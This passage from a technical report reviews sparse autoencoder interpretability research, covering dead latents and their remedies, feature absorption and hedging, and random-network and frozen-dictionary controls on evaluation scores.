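A month before that explanation, Anthropic had proposed replacing resampling with ghost grads, a method that gives dead latents an artificial gradient. At each step, the SAE first reconstructs its input as usual. The dead latents alone are then used to reconstruct the remaining error, with an exponential function in place of ReLU. Unlike ReLU, the exponential always has a positive value and slope, so training can change a latent however negative its zᵢ is. The method scales the dead latents' output to half the size of the error, then adds the mismatch between the two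 to the loss, with the same weight as the ordinary reconstruction error.

Ghost grads left few dead latents, often none, but roughly doubled the compute needed to train an SAE. Anthropic argued that this was often worthwhile because more than half the latents in a very large SAE could die even with resampling. If so, a smaller SAE with ghost grads could need less compute than a larger one with resampling to get the same number of live latents.

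In February, Anthropic reported a bug that had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so ghost grads applied to all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse, which suggested that ghost grads' benefit did not come only from reviving dead latents. The method had helped a great deal on one-layer models, but early experiments showed little difference on larger ones. In March, Anthropic wrote that several of its earlier improvements no longer made a meaningful difference after other fixes, and it added notices to its posts on ghost grads saying its views had changed.

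On 19 April, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* reported that Google DeepMind had replicated ghost grads and found that they did worse than resampling. Multiplying the extra loss by the share of latents that were dead made the method competitive, though not clearly better. The original version gave the extra loss the same weight whether 1 percent or 50 percent of latents were dead, so a few dead latents could have a large influence on training. With the correction, that influence fades as the latents recover. Anthropic had publicly lost confidence in the method before this replication appeared.

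The same month, Anthropic described a new training procedure that left under 1 percent of latents dead without resampling or ghost grads. It initialized each latent's encoder weights as a copy of its decoder direction, so that the latent first responded to inputs it could help reconstruct. It also raised the penalty weight λ from zero over the first 5 percent of training, which gave latents time to become useful before the full penalty applied. Both changes fit the February diagnosis. But Anthropic had chosen them to lower the overall loss and had not tested every change separately, so the diagnosis may not have led to the fix.

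### Dead latents in the largest SAEs

The low figure did not hold at the next scale. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues used the April procedure to train three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, counting a latent as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 percent of latents were dead in the smallest SAE, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest. The largest had eight times as many latents as the middle one (34 million versus 4 million) but only about four times as many live ones.

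OpenAI published a more effective remedy in June, in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues; conference version 2025). The team found that up to 90 percent of latents died in tests on the small model GPT-2 if they did nothing to prevent it. To keep latents alive, they started the encoder and decoder with matching directions, a method Anthropic had introduced at about the same time, and added an extra loss called AuxK, modeled on ghost grads. AuxK trains a limited number of dead latents, typically 512, to reconstruct the SAE's remaining error. It usually has a weight of 1/32 and adds about 10 percent to the computation, compared with about 100 percent for ghost grads. In an SAE with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4, 7 percent were dead.

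| SAE trained on | Published | Latents | Dead | Live latents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | April 2024 | 131,072 | over 50% | under 66,000 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | May 2024 | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | May 2024 | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | May 2024 | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | June 2024 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

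The GPT-2 XL figure comes from Google DeepMind, which used the SAE for experiments on controlling a model's output and did not consider it a particularly good one. The GPT-4 SAE had half as many latents as the largest Claude SAE, but more live ones. The GPT-4 and Claude teams used different types of SAE on different language models, so this is not a controlled comparison of remedies. But both teams counted a latent as dead if it had not activated for 10 million tokens, and the gap between 65 and 7 percent is too large to be explained by a difference in definition.

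Later work supports OpenAI's remedy. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) trained SAEs on three layers of the language model Qwen3-8B. In standard SAEs, between 61 and 83 percent of latents were dead without an auxiliary loss for dead latents, and almost none were dead with one. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) used SAEs on the text representations behind a medical search system, where an auxiliary loss cut the share of dead latents from 29 to 0.4 percent. Usable SAEs can also be trained without such a loss. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) explains that Gemma Scope relied instead on matching initial directions, gradual increases in the learning rate and penalty, and other measures.

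Even with an auxiliary loss, latents can end up nearly dead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, found such latents in two common types of SAE when they used few latents per input. These latents still fired occasionally, but too rarely for the training procedure to count them as alive. *SynthSAEBench* attributes this to training having settled on a poor solution. As with the ultralow cluster in 2023, whether such latents count as dead depends on how long one waits for them to fire.

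### Latents that are dead from the start

In 2026, the failure of these remedies on some models led researchers to another cause. In an ICML paper, *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) used the same SAE settings on two models and found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72 percent on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Most of the latents were already dead before the first training step, although the researchers had expected unusually large activations to disrupt training gradually.

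The cause was a few dimensions of the activations that had large, nearly constant values on every input. If μ is the average activation, the value before ReLU at the start of training splits into two parts:

zᵢ = wᵢ·μ + wᵢ·(x − μ)

Only the second part depends on the input. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A weight of −0.01 on the large dimension subtracts 10 from zᵢ, which the other dimensions can hardly ever offset, so the latent almost never activates. A weight of +0.01 adds 10, so the latent activates on almost every input.

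Simon and colleagues measured the severity of the problem by the ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. For an SAE with randomly chosen encoder directions, they derived the share of latents that ReLU would silence on every one of N inputs:

P(dead) = Φ(−C/γ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. The formula gives a dead share of about one latent in 100,000 for γ = 1, 20 percent for γ = 5 and 39 percent for γ = 15. The share approaches 50 percent as γ grows, because half of the random directions point away from the mean. It can go much higher in a TopK SAE, because the k latents that point most strongly toward the mean are selected on every input. If an SAE keeps 64 of its 8,192 latents on each input, the limit is 99.2 percent.

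Activations are only approximately normally distributed, but γ predicted actual death rates well. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the initial share of dead latents was 0.82 for latents silenced by ReLU and 0.89 for latents that never ranked in the top k.

The SAE can repair this during training by learning to subtract the mean from its input, but it learns the mean slowly. On artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90 percent of latents were still dead after two million steps. AuxK did little for them because it also applies ReLU, so it gives no gradient to a latent whose zᵢ is always negative. Ghost grads had avoided this particular problem by using an exponential. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reported the same problem with AuxK and restored the gradient by replacing ReLU in the auxiliary loss with a function that lets small negative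 values through.

A simpler remedy is to start training with the mean already subtracted from the activations. On one layer of ESM3, a protein model, about 75 percent of latents were dead after ordinary training, about 25 percent with AuxK, and almost none with this correction. A corrected SAE with 2,048 latents also captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncorrected one with 8,192 captured 73. The correction failed on the representative layer of only one model, the genomic model Evo 1, whose activations varied in so few directions that most latents still could not rank in the top k. Rescaling the activations to vary equally in all directions solved that problem.

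According to the paper's lay summary, 50 to 95 percent of latents go unused in many networks, especially in biology and vision. This range should not be applied to language models in general, since Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried. They did not analyze how a sparsity penalty kills latents during training, so their result adds to Anthropic's 2024 explanation rather than replacing it.

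Bricken and colleagues had in effect used the correction in 2023, when they set the initial offset to a kind of average of the data. OpenAI did the same. Anthropic's April 2024 procedure started the offsets at zero, and nobody had yet explained when the difference would matter. Simon and colleagues did not test Claude 3 Sonnet, so it is unclear whether starting at zero contributed to its 65 percent rate of dead latents.

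### What the other groups added

This case is weak evidence that a crowd finds flaws sooner. The first team had already made the discovery, so other groups did not speed it up. Anthropic, which invented ghost grads, also found its own bug, reported the method's weak results on larger models and changed its recommendation before Google DeepMind published.

There is better evidence that outsiders sped up the diagnosis. Anthropic's February note started from a pattern that Nanda had found and Anthropic had not reported. But Anthropic had discussed its early results with several outside researchers, including Nanda, and invited them to comment. It also published a summary of Nanda's replication alongside its own paper. One capable outsider with early access was enough, and a small skeptical team could have filled that role without a crowded field.

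Having several groups work on dead latents helped most with finding remedies. Anthropic had largely given up on ghost grads by March 2024, and the idea might have ended there if everyone had done the same. OpenAI turned it into a method that needed less compute, worked at 16 million latents and was adopted by many later groups. In Zollman's models, a field benefits in this way when some scientists keep trying an approach after others have dropped it. The outlier problem became obvious only when researchers applied SAEs to proteins and images, where the usual remedies failed. A team that tested only language models might never have needed to look for it.

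### Time, people and computing

Anthropic's October 2023 paper already reported dead latents, so their discovery lag is zero. The explanation of the ultralow cluster came four months later, a procedure that left under 1 percent of latents dead came after six months, and OpenAI's result at 16 million latents came after eight. The outlier explanation came about two years and seven months after the first report.

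Few people worked directly on the diagnosis. Two members of Anthropic's team, Bricken and Templeton, introduced resampling, and two wrote the proposal for ghost grads. The February note had three authors. If they had worked on nothing else since October, they would have spent one person-year, or a fifth of a year's work for a group of five. The teams around them were larger. Anthropic's interpretability team had 17 members by April 2024, when Anthropic estimated that the whole field had perhaps 50 full-time positions. Google DeepMind's update had seven authors and covered several other topics, OpenAI's paper had nine, and the outlier paper had three.

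Nanda found the shared direction using SAEs that each took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics card. Each was trained on 2 billion tokens, a quarter of the number of activations Anthropic had used. Showing that a remedy worked at full scale took far more computing. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens and had to split it into 512 parts to run it across many processors, which few groups outside the large companies could have afforded.

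OpenAI released its code, a set of SAEs for GPT-2 and a viewer for their latents. Nanda released two trained SAEs, rough training code and a tutorial that loaded one of the SAEs in a web browser. The commenter who explained the rare latents used that SAE to check part of the argument without having to train one.

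## Feature absorption: a flaw that follows from the training objective

Counting reveals dead latents, but feature absorption affects latents that seem to work. A latent for a general concept fails to activate on some instances because a more specific latent has absorbed its direction. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the flaw in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and found their main example in Gemma Scope. One latent there seems to detect words that start with S, and it activates on most of them but not on "short". A different latent activates on "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, and its direction includes part of the direction for "starts with S".

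The SAE's description of the model is incomplete, because the model still represents the first letter of "short". The model can name the letter, and a linear probe can read it from the activations.

Bricken and colleagues described a milder effect, feature splitting, in 2023. In a larger dictionary, one latent for "starts with L" may become two, one for capital L and one for lowercase. A user can find both and tell what each covers. With absorption, a latent matches its description except on a few words, and nothing about the latent indicates which words.

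### Why training favors absorption

Let f₁ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and f₂ its direction for "short". Both have length one and they are perpendicular. The feature f₂ never occurs without f₁, since "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues considered two latents whose encoder weights w and decoder directions d depend on a number δ between 0 (no absorption) and 1 (full absorption):

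w₁ = f₁ − δf₂,  d₁ = f₁

w₂ = f₂,  d₂ = f₂ + δf₁

On another word that starts with S, the activations x equal f₁. The first latent has activation 1, the second has 0, and the SAE rebuilds f₁ exactly. On "short", x is f₁ + f₂. The first latent's activation is 1 − δ and the second's is 1, so the reconstruction is

x̂ = (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The δ cancels, so reconstruction is perfect at every degree of absorption. But the total activation on "short" is 2 − δ, which falls as δ rises. If the two features occur together with probability p₁₁, and f₁ occurs alone with probability p₁₀, the average total activation is

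p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

Suppose f₁ is present in 25 percent of inputs and f₂ in 5 percent. Then p₁₁ is 0.05 and p₁₀ is 0.20, and full absorption cuts the average from 0.30 to 0.25.

This overstates the saving, because d₂ gets longer as δ rises, whereas SAEs usually keep every direction at length one. The second latent's activation on "short" must then be √(1 + δ²), but absorption still pays:

| δ | Average total activation, d₂ free to lengthen | Average total activation, d₂ at length one |
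|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.271 |

When directions have length one, the activations in an exact reconstruction must add up to at least the length of the vector they rebuild. For "short", that length is √2, and full absorption reaches this minimum. For the same reason, a single latent with activation 5 gave a lower total than two with activations 3 and 4 in the earlier example.

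The hierarchy matters because it means the second latent never has to represent f₂ alone. If "short" sometimes occurred without "starts with S", a latent with the direction f₁ + f₂ would reconstruct those inputs poorly. Absorption also helps TopK SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty, because it frees one of the k places for another latent.

*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, an October 2024 follow-up by the same group, tested the explanation on artificial data with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. One feature was present in 25 percent of inputs and the others in 5 percent each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features occurred only alongside the common one, the common feature's latent did not activate on those inputs, and the rarer feature's latent activated at 1.42, close to √2.

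Less tidy data produced partial absorption. When the strength of the common feature varied slightly, its latent activated at 0.20 on a typical input containing both features, and not at all on such inputs when the common feature was weak. In another test, the rarer feature occurred alone 5 percent of the time. The common feature's latent then activated at 0.61 on inputs containing both features, but it did not activate on them when the penalty was four times as large.

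The theory came after the observation. The September 2024 paper offered the sparsity explanation as a hypothesis. Toy experiments supported it the following month, and a later version of the paper added the proof.

### From a spelling test to a measurement

The team found absorption while investigating a different question. Joseph Bloom of Decode Research supervised the project, which was part of the 2024 round of LASR Labs, a London AI safety research program. The workshop version of *A is for Absorption* presents the project as a case study in evaluating SAEs, at a time when researchers disagreed about the criteria. In the discussion under the paper's LessWrong summary, Bloom explained that the team first asked whether the language model Gemma-2-2B could identify first letters, and then which latents carried the information. They expected to find 26 latents, one per letter, but couldn't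 find a set that worked.

First letters made a good test case because anyone can check the right answer mechanically. The team gave the model a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activations at the new word. They trained linear probes on 80 percent of the words and kept the rest for testing. The probes gave the team a baseline, as well as a direction for each letter that they could compare with the latents.

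For the word "short", the team used an SAE with about 16,000 latents on an early layer. Its "starts with S" latent had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the "starts with S" latent's. But the "short" latent activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for the answer S. When the team first removed the probe's direction from the latent, setting it to zero had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the model used the absorbed part of the latent to name the letter.

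To count such cases automatically, Chanin and colleagues identified the main latent or latents for each letter. They then collected words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of these latents was active. For each word, they estimated how much setting each active latent to zero would change the model's answer. They counted the word as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and its effect was clearly larger than the next latent's. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the probe correctly classified as starting with the letter.

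The team applied the first-letter task to more than 200 Gemma Scope SAEs, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. No SAE's latents performed as well as the probes, and absorption appeared in every SAE they tested for it. Rates were higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer latents active per token. Both patterns fit the derivation, since a larger dictionary has room for more word-specific latents, and the training objective favors them more when it puts more weight on sparsity. Letter latents in the sparsest SAEs gave few false alarms but missed many words, while those in the least sparse missed few words but gave many false alarms. Absorption also appeared in SAEs the team trained on two other small language models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

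These rates probably understate absorption. The count leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops at layer 17, because by about layer 18 the model has moved the first-letter information to another position, so changing a latent at the original word has little effect. The version of the test in *SAEBench* (2025) includes partial and shared absorption. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that this version directly measures how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction, so it works more consistently across layers.

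One of two objections from LessWrong readers was that spelling is such an odd task for a language model that it might not be representative. The derivation applies to any pair of concepts where one implies the other, such as dogs and animals, but the first paper had measured absorption only for first letters. An example outside spelling came the next year, from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent responded to female words, including the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not respond to "Lily", which had its own latent.

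Absorption complicates explanations of the model's behavior. If the main latent means "starts with E, except for elephant", an explanation of how the model spells needs that latent plus a large number of word-specific ones. A more serious problem for safety is that nobody has a list of the exceptions when the concept is harder to check than spelling. If a latent for deception failed to activate on some kinds of deception, its users would have no probe with known answers to detect the gap.

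### Matryoshka SAEs and feature hedging

The first proposed fix was to make each latent's encoder weights equal its decoder direction, since absorption requires them to differ. This worked in the *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* experiments, even with ten features in nine dimensions. *Broken Latents*, a sequel, reported that SAEs with this constraint still seemed to suffer from absorption, or something like it, on Gemma-2-2B. The fix also failed on artificial data when the SAE had fewer latents than the data had features.

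*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) presented a more successful design. A Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries nested like Russian dolls. In the main experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activations by themselves, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss sums the reconstruction errors of all five dictionaries.

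This discourages absorption. If the smallest dictionary in the two-feature example holds only the "starts with S" latent, it produces (1 − δ)f₁ on "short", with a squared error of 1 + δ². Absorption now increases the loss because the smallest dictionary has no "short" latent to supply the missing part of f₁.

Bussmann and colleagues compared the design with BatchTopK, a standard SAE type that fixes the average number of active latents, at 40 active latents per token:

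| Measure | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The tenfold drop in absorption came with a loss of two percentage points of explained variance and about 50 percent more training time. The worse reconstruction is expected, since absorption lets an ordinary SAE reconstruct more with the same number of latents. Anyone choosing between the two by explained variance would pick the one with far more absorption. On most other tests, Matryoshka SAEs also held steady or improved as their dictionaries grew, while other types often got worse. Bussmann and colleagues concluded that absorption came from a shortsighted training objective rather than a fundamental limit of SAEs.

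Two months later, *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that the repair makes another fault worse. The 1 in the error of 1 + δ² comes from f₂, which has no latent in the smallest dictionary. Training can reduce that part of the error by tilting the "starts with S" latent toward f₂. With the probabilities above, and ignoring offsets and the penalty, the best single direction is about 0.97f₁ + 0.23f₂. It lowers the average squared error from 0.050 to 0.038, but the latent no longer represents one concept. In the paper, a one-latent SAE trained on data with these probabilities had an f₂ component about a quarter the size of its f₁ component, close to the calculated ratio of 0.24.

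They called this feature hedging. It results from the reconstruction error rather than the demand for sparsity, which causes absorption. Hedging can occur whenever concepts are correlated, even if neither implies the other, as absorption requires. Absorption gets worse in wide SAEs and hedging in narrow ones, so changing the width reduces one fault but worsens the other.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had been representing part of a concept that now had its own latent, its direction should shift along the new latent's direction. They measured this shift and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, and was still above zero at 65,536. The innermost dictionary of Bussmann and colleagues'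 SAE has 2,048 latents, which is in the range where hedging is severe. Changing the weight of the inner dictionaries in the loss improved the balance between hedging and absorption but eliminated neither.

By 2026, researchers could greatly reduce absorption on the first-letter test but had not eliminated it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) credits the Matryoshka design with substantially less absorption but describes the faults of SAEs as not fully resolved. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes another hierarchical design, measures absorption with the same test. The evidence of progress since 2024 therefore comes largely from one kind of test, and a design could do well on spelling without doing equally well on concepts that matter for safety.

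The theory has also developed further. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, asked when an SAE should represent several related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, by one shared direction for fruit. Suppose k of them are present at once, each with a distinctive part of squared length α², and each active latent costs λ. Separate latents cost kλ and leave no error. A single shared latent costs λ and leaves an error of kα². The shared latent is cheaper when

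λ > α²k/(k − 1)

For α² = 0.5, the threshold is 1 with two concepts present and 0.625 with five. Trained SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings on artificial data.

Zhang and colleagues call this absorption too, though here the specific concepts disappear into the general one, the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues described. Zhang and colleagues also describe hedging as a mismatch between encoder and decoder, and rule it out in their SAEs because the two are closely aligned. But hedging as originally defined affects both in the same way, so close alignment can't rule it out. When many groups work on one method, it can be hard to see that they are using the same terms but measuring different things.

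### Could someone have found it in 2023?

The derivation fits on a page and uses only what was known in October 2023. Researchers had been training SAEs on artificial data since December 2022, and to test for absorption they needed only to add a rule that one feature implies another. The toy experiment uses four latents and would run on almost any computer. A skeptical team that asked what the loss rewards when concepts are nested could probably have predicted absorption within weeks of Anthropic's first paper.

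But no one is known to have done so, and the right question looks more obvious in hindsight than it was. By the summer of 2024, other groups had published several clues. Templeton and colleagues, among others, had noticed that latents often missed cases they should have covered. Another group, including Bloom and Nanda, had broken latents into simpler parts and found that one for Einstein contained "starts with E". This is the decoder half of absorption, and a member of that group was supervising the spelling project. One well-read team was enough to connect these observations.

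A derivation also can't show how common absorption is in a real language model. The full measurement depended much more on the surge, because it relied on Gemma Scope's sparse autoencoders. The team lacked the computing power to train more than a few of its own. Those few were enough to show that absorption occurs in real models, so a small team could have made the basic discovery without Gemma Scope, but it would have struggled to show that no available width or sparsity avoids the problem.

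The spelling team spent its project on an evaluation, so it looked more like a skeptical team than a typical member of the crowd. But its members worked within the field. Bloom and Chanin also develop SAELens, a software library for training SAEs. The negative result still brought the team recognition, and *A is for Absorption* was an oral presentation at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025.

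### What the discovery cost

Feature absorption went undiscovered for 11 months, from October 2023 to September 2024. Matryoshka SAEs followed about six months later, and the paper on hedging two months after that.

*A is for Absorption* has six authors, four of whom contributed equally. Gemma Scope came out in August, less than two months before the paper. If all six authors worked full time for two months, the paper took one person-year, or a fifth of a group-year. Any work before Gemma Scope's release would add to that. The hedging paper has three authors, and the Matryoshka paper has four.

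Each SAE that the team trained for the absorption paper needed 500 million tokens, a quarter of what Nanda used for each SAE in the 2023 replication, and a single graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory. The team took the rest of the SAEs from Gemma Scope, the training code from SAELens, and the pages on individual latents from Neuronpedia. It added a website where readers can browse the absorbed words.

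## Random networks and random dictionaries: do the standard scores mean anything?

Most latents can't be checked against known correct answers, as they can in the spelling test, so researchers judge an SAE by its explained variance, its auto-interpretability score and a few tests of whether its latents are useful. These scores are informative only if a meaningless control does badly on them, and researchers have tried two kinds. One is an ordinary SAE trained on a language model that has random weights and so has learned nothing. The other is an SAE with random parts, trained on an ordinary language model.

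### Anthropic's shuffled model

Bricken and colleagues ran the first control of this kind for their October 2023 paper. They shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of their one-layer model, which kept the distribution of weights but destroyed whatever the model had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the SAE's latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or a period. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and the team could not find a sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training gives a model's activations more structure than the text alone supplies.

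Two of their three measures supported this. When a team member rated latents by hand, those from the trained model scored higher. In the second test, a language model used each latent's description to judge which tokens the latent would make more likely to come next. Median accuracy was 74 percent for the trained model's latents and 50 percent, or chance, for the shuffled model's. The shuffled model was unlikely to do better, because its output weights were scrambled too.

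On the third measure, the auto-interpretability score, the shuffled model's latents had the higher median (reported in an appendix). The team traced this to single-token latents, defined as latents whose most active token was the same in all 20 of their top examples. Such latents are very easy to describe and predict. The shuffled model had more of them, and its single-token latents fired on the same token even when only weakly active. Among the remaining latents, the trained model's scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about as poorly as ordinary neurons.

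Anthropic's first SAE paper already contained evidence that automated interpretability scores could be higher for a network that had learned nothing than for a trained one. The same paper called automated interpretability a strong contender for recognizing good latents.

### Trained and random Pythia models

In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) at the University of Bristol repeated the control on a much larger scale, in a paper first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on five versions of each model:

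- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same random model, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output
- a noise control, in which the trained model received a new random vector for every token, so that two occurrences of "file" had nothing in common

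A language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE. It then read passages with some tokens marked and used the descriptions to judge whether the latents were active on those tokens. The resulting auto-interpretability scores were similar for trained and random models at every size, and far from those of the noise control. In the later layers of the largest model, the trained version's scores even dropped. Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and random models, and often much lower for the noise control.

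The similarity held when the team trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text. They also tried a much weaker SAE on the 1-billion-parameter model, with a dictionary only twice as large as the activations and four active latents per token. Its explained variance was clearly worse, but its auto-interpretability scores were about the same, so an SAE can get a good score even when it reconstructs activations poorly.

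A simple argument shows how a random network can yield interpretable latents. Suppose the input to a layer is already a sparse combination of features, with directions in the columns of D and activations in z:

x = Dz + noise

If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, its output is

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

The same sparse features remain, in new directions, and an SAE can look for them. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random networks with such steps seem to preserve sparse structure and may add some. They did not determine which of these effects explains the Pythia results.

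The noise control scores so badly because it breaks the link between the text and the activations. The auto-interpretability score therefore does measure whether a latent tracks a consistent property of the text, but a high score does not show that the model had to learn that property.

### The single-token reply

Other SAE researchers accepted the result but blamed the scoring method. They pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to describe and that a random network has plenty of them. The sampled latents in the paper fit this explanation. In the randomized versions of the largest model, one latent fired on "small", another on "tasks" and a third on "Stark", while one in the trained model fired on words in phrases about economic development.

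The descriptions can hide this difference. The language model described the "Stark" latent as representing people or entities with authority over something, although the latent's top examples included a Mississippi town, a lighting designer's company and the film character Tony Stark. Someone who read only the description might think a random network had a concept of authority.

Heap and colleagues had already looked for a measure that would separate the models. For each latent they took its strongest examples and calculated the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on each token t. The entropy of these shares is

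H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among 20 tokens has an entropy of ln 20, or about 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. It was consistently high in the noise control, so high entropy alone does not indicate quality.

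A later, retitled version of the paper plotted each latent's entropy against its auto-interpretability score for the largest model. In the random versions, latents that fired on more tokens generally had worse descriptions. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

This largely confirms the explanation in Anthropic's 2023 appendix and rebuts the strongest reading of the Bristol result, that SAEs find the same things in trained and random networks. But a good average auto-interpretability score is still weak evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned, because the average mixes abstract latents with ones that detect a single word. Heap and colleagues recommended that interpretability researchers routinely include a random network as a control.

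### Known features and frozen dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues studied random dictionaries instead of random networks. They began with artificial data, where they could check the latents against known features. They placed 3,200 features at random in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 present at a time, and trained four types of SAE with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

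When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three types explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK, for example, found close matches for 3 of the 3,200). In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred up to 20,000 times as often as the rarest. All four types then explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them very common.

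The frequencies chosen for the features explain how an SAE can score so well on explained variance and so badly on recovering features. These frequencies imply that the most common 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of all occurrences, and the rarer half for less than 1 percent. An SAE could therefore miss the rarer half and lose almost no explained variance. This is troubling for safety research because the concepts of most interest, such as deception, may be rare.

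TopK's success in the simpler setting shows that the features were recoverable. TopK also did best when Korznikov and colleagues used SynthSAEBench, whose artificial features are correlated. But nobody knows how closely either dataset resembles a real model's activations, so the recovery rates can't be applied to real models.

The second part of the paper therefore used real activations, mainly from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. It compared normally trained SAEs, each with 73,728 latents, with three controls whose training was restricted. In the frozen-decoder control, every latent kept its random starting direction. In the frozen-encoder control, the encoder weights stayed random, so training could change only the decoder and the threshold at which each latent activates. In the soft-frozen control, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with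 their random starting directions.

| BatchTopK SAE, 160 active latents | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing columns show how accurately a classifier detects a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from the one or five most relevant latents. Guessing would score 0.50. The causal editing test replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for another city, such as Tokyo. It checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan while still associating it with the French language.

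The paper's abstract reports scores of 0.87 for the controls and 0.90 for trained SAEs on auto-interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on editing. The control scores come from two different controls. The frozen decoder produced the probing score, and the soft-frozen decoder produced the other two but scored only 0.66 on probing. The trained SAE also had a clearer lead with five latents. In tests with three random seeds across several layers and models, trained SAEs had a statistically significant advantage in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training helps, but less than one would expect if the scores depended on finding the right directions.

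Auto-interpretability and probing scores depend only on when the latents activate, and therefore on the encoder. The frozen-decoder and soft-frozen controls both train the encoder freely, so their good scores may come from learned activation patterns. The frozen encoder is the stricter control for these scores, and it did much worse, with only about 30 percent of its latents scoring above 0.7 on auto-interpretability. Training therefore does affect the auto-interpretability score, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the decoder directions are right.

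The soft-frozen control also allows more learning than its name suggests. If r is a latent's starting direction, the latent can move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction perpendicular to r. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A latent that points u at a real feature would have a similarity of about 0.6 with that feature, nearly 30 times the typical chance value. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that a given feature has a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within 0.8 of any latent's starting direction. This rules out a perfect match but leaves plenty of room for a partial one. When they raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.69, but probing and editing fell only to 0.64 and 0.68.

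The soft-frozen result is therefore best read as evidence that an SAE can score well when its directions are badly wrong rather than random. That is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat a direction as one of the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues described their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method.

### Different seeds, different latents

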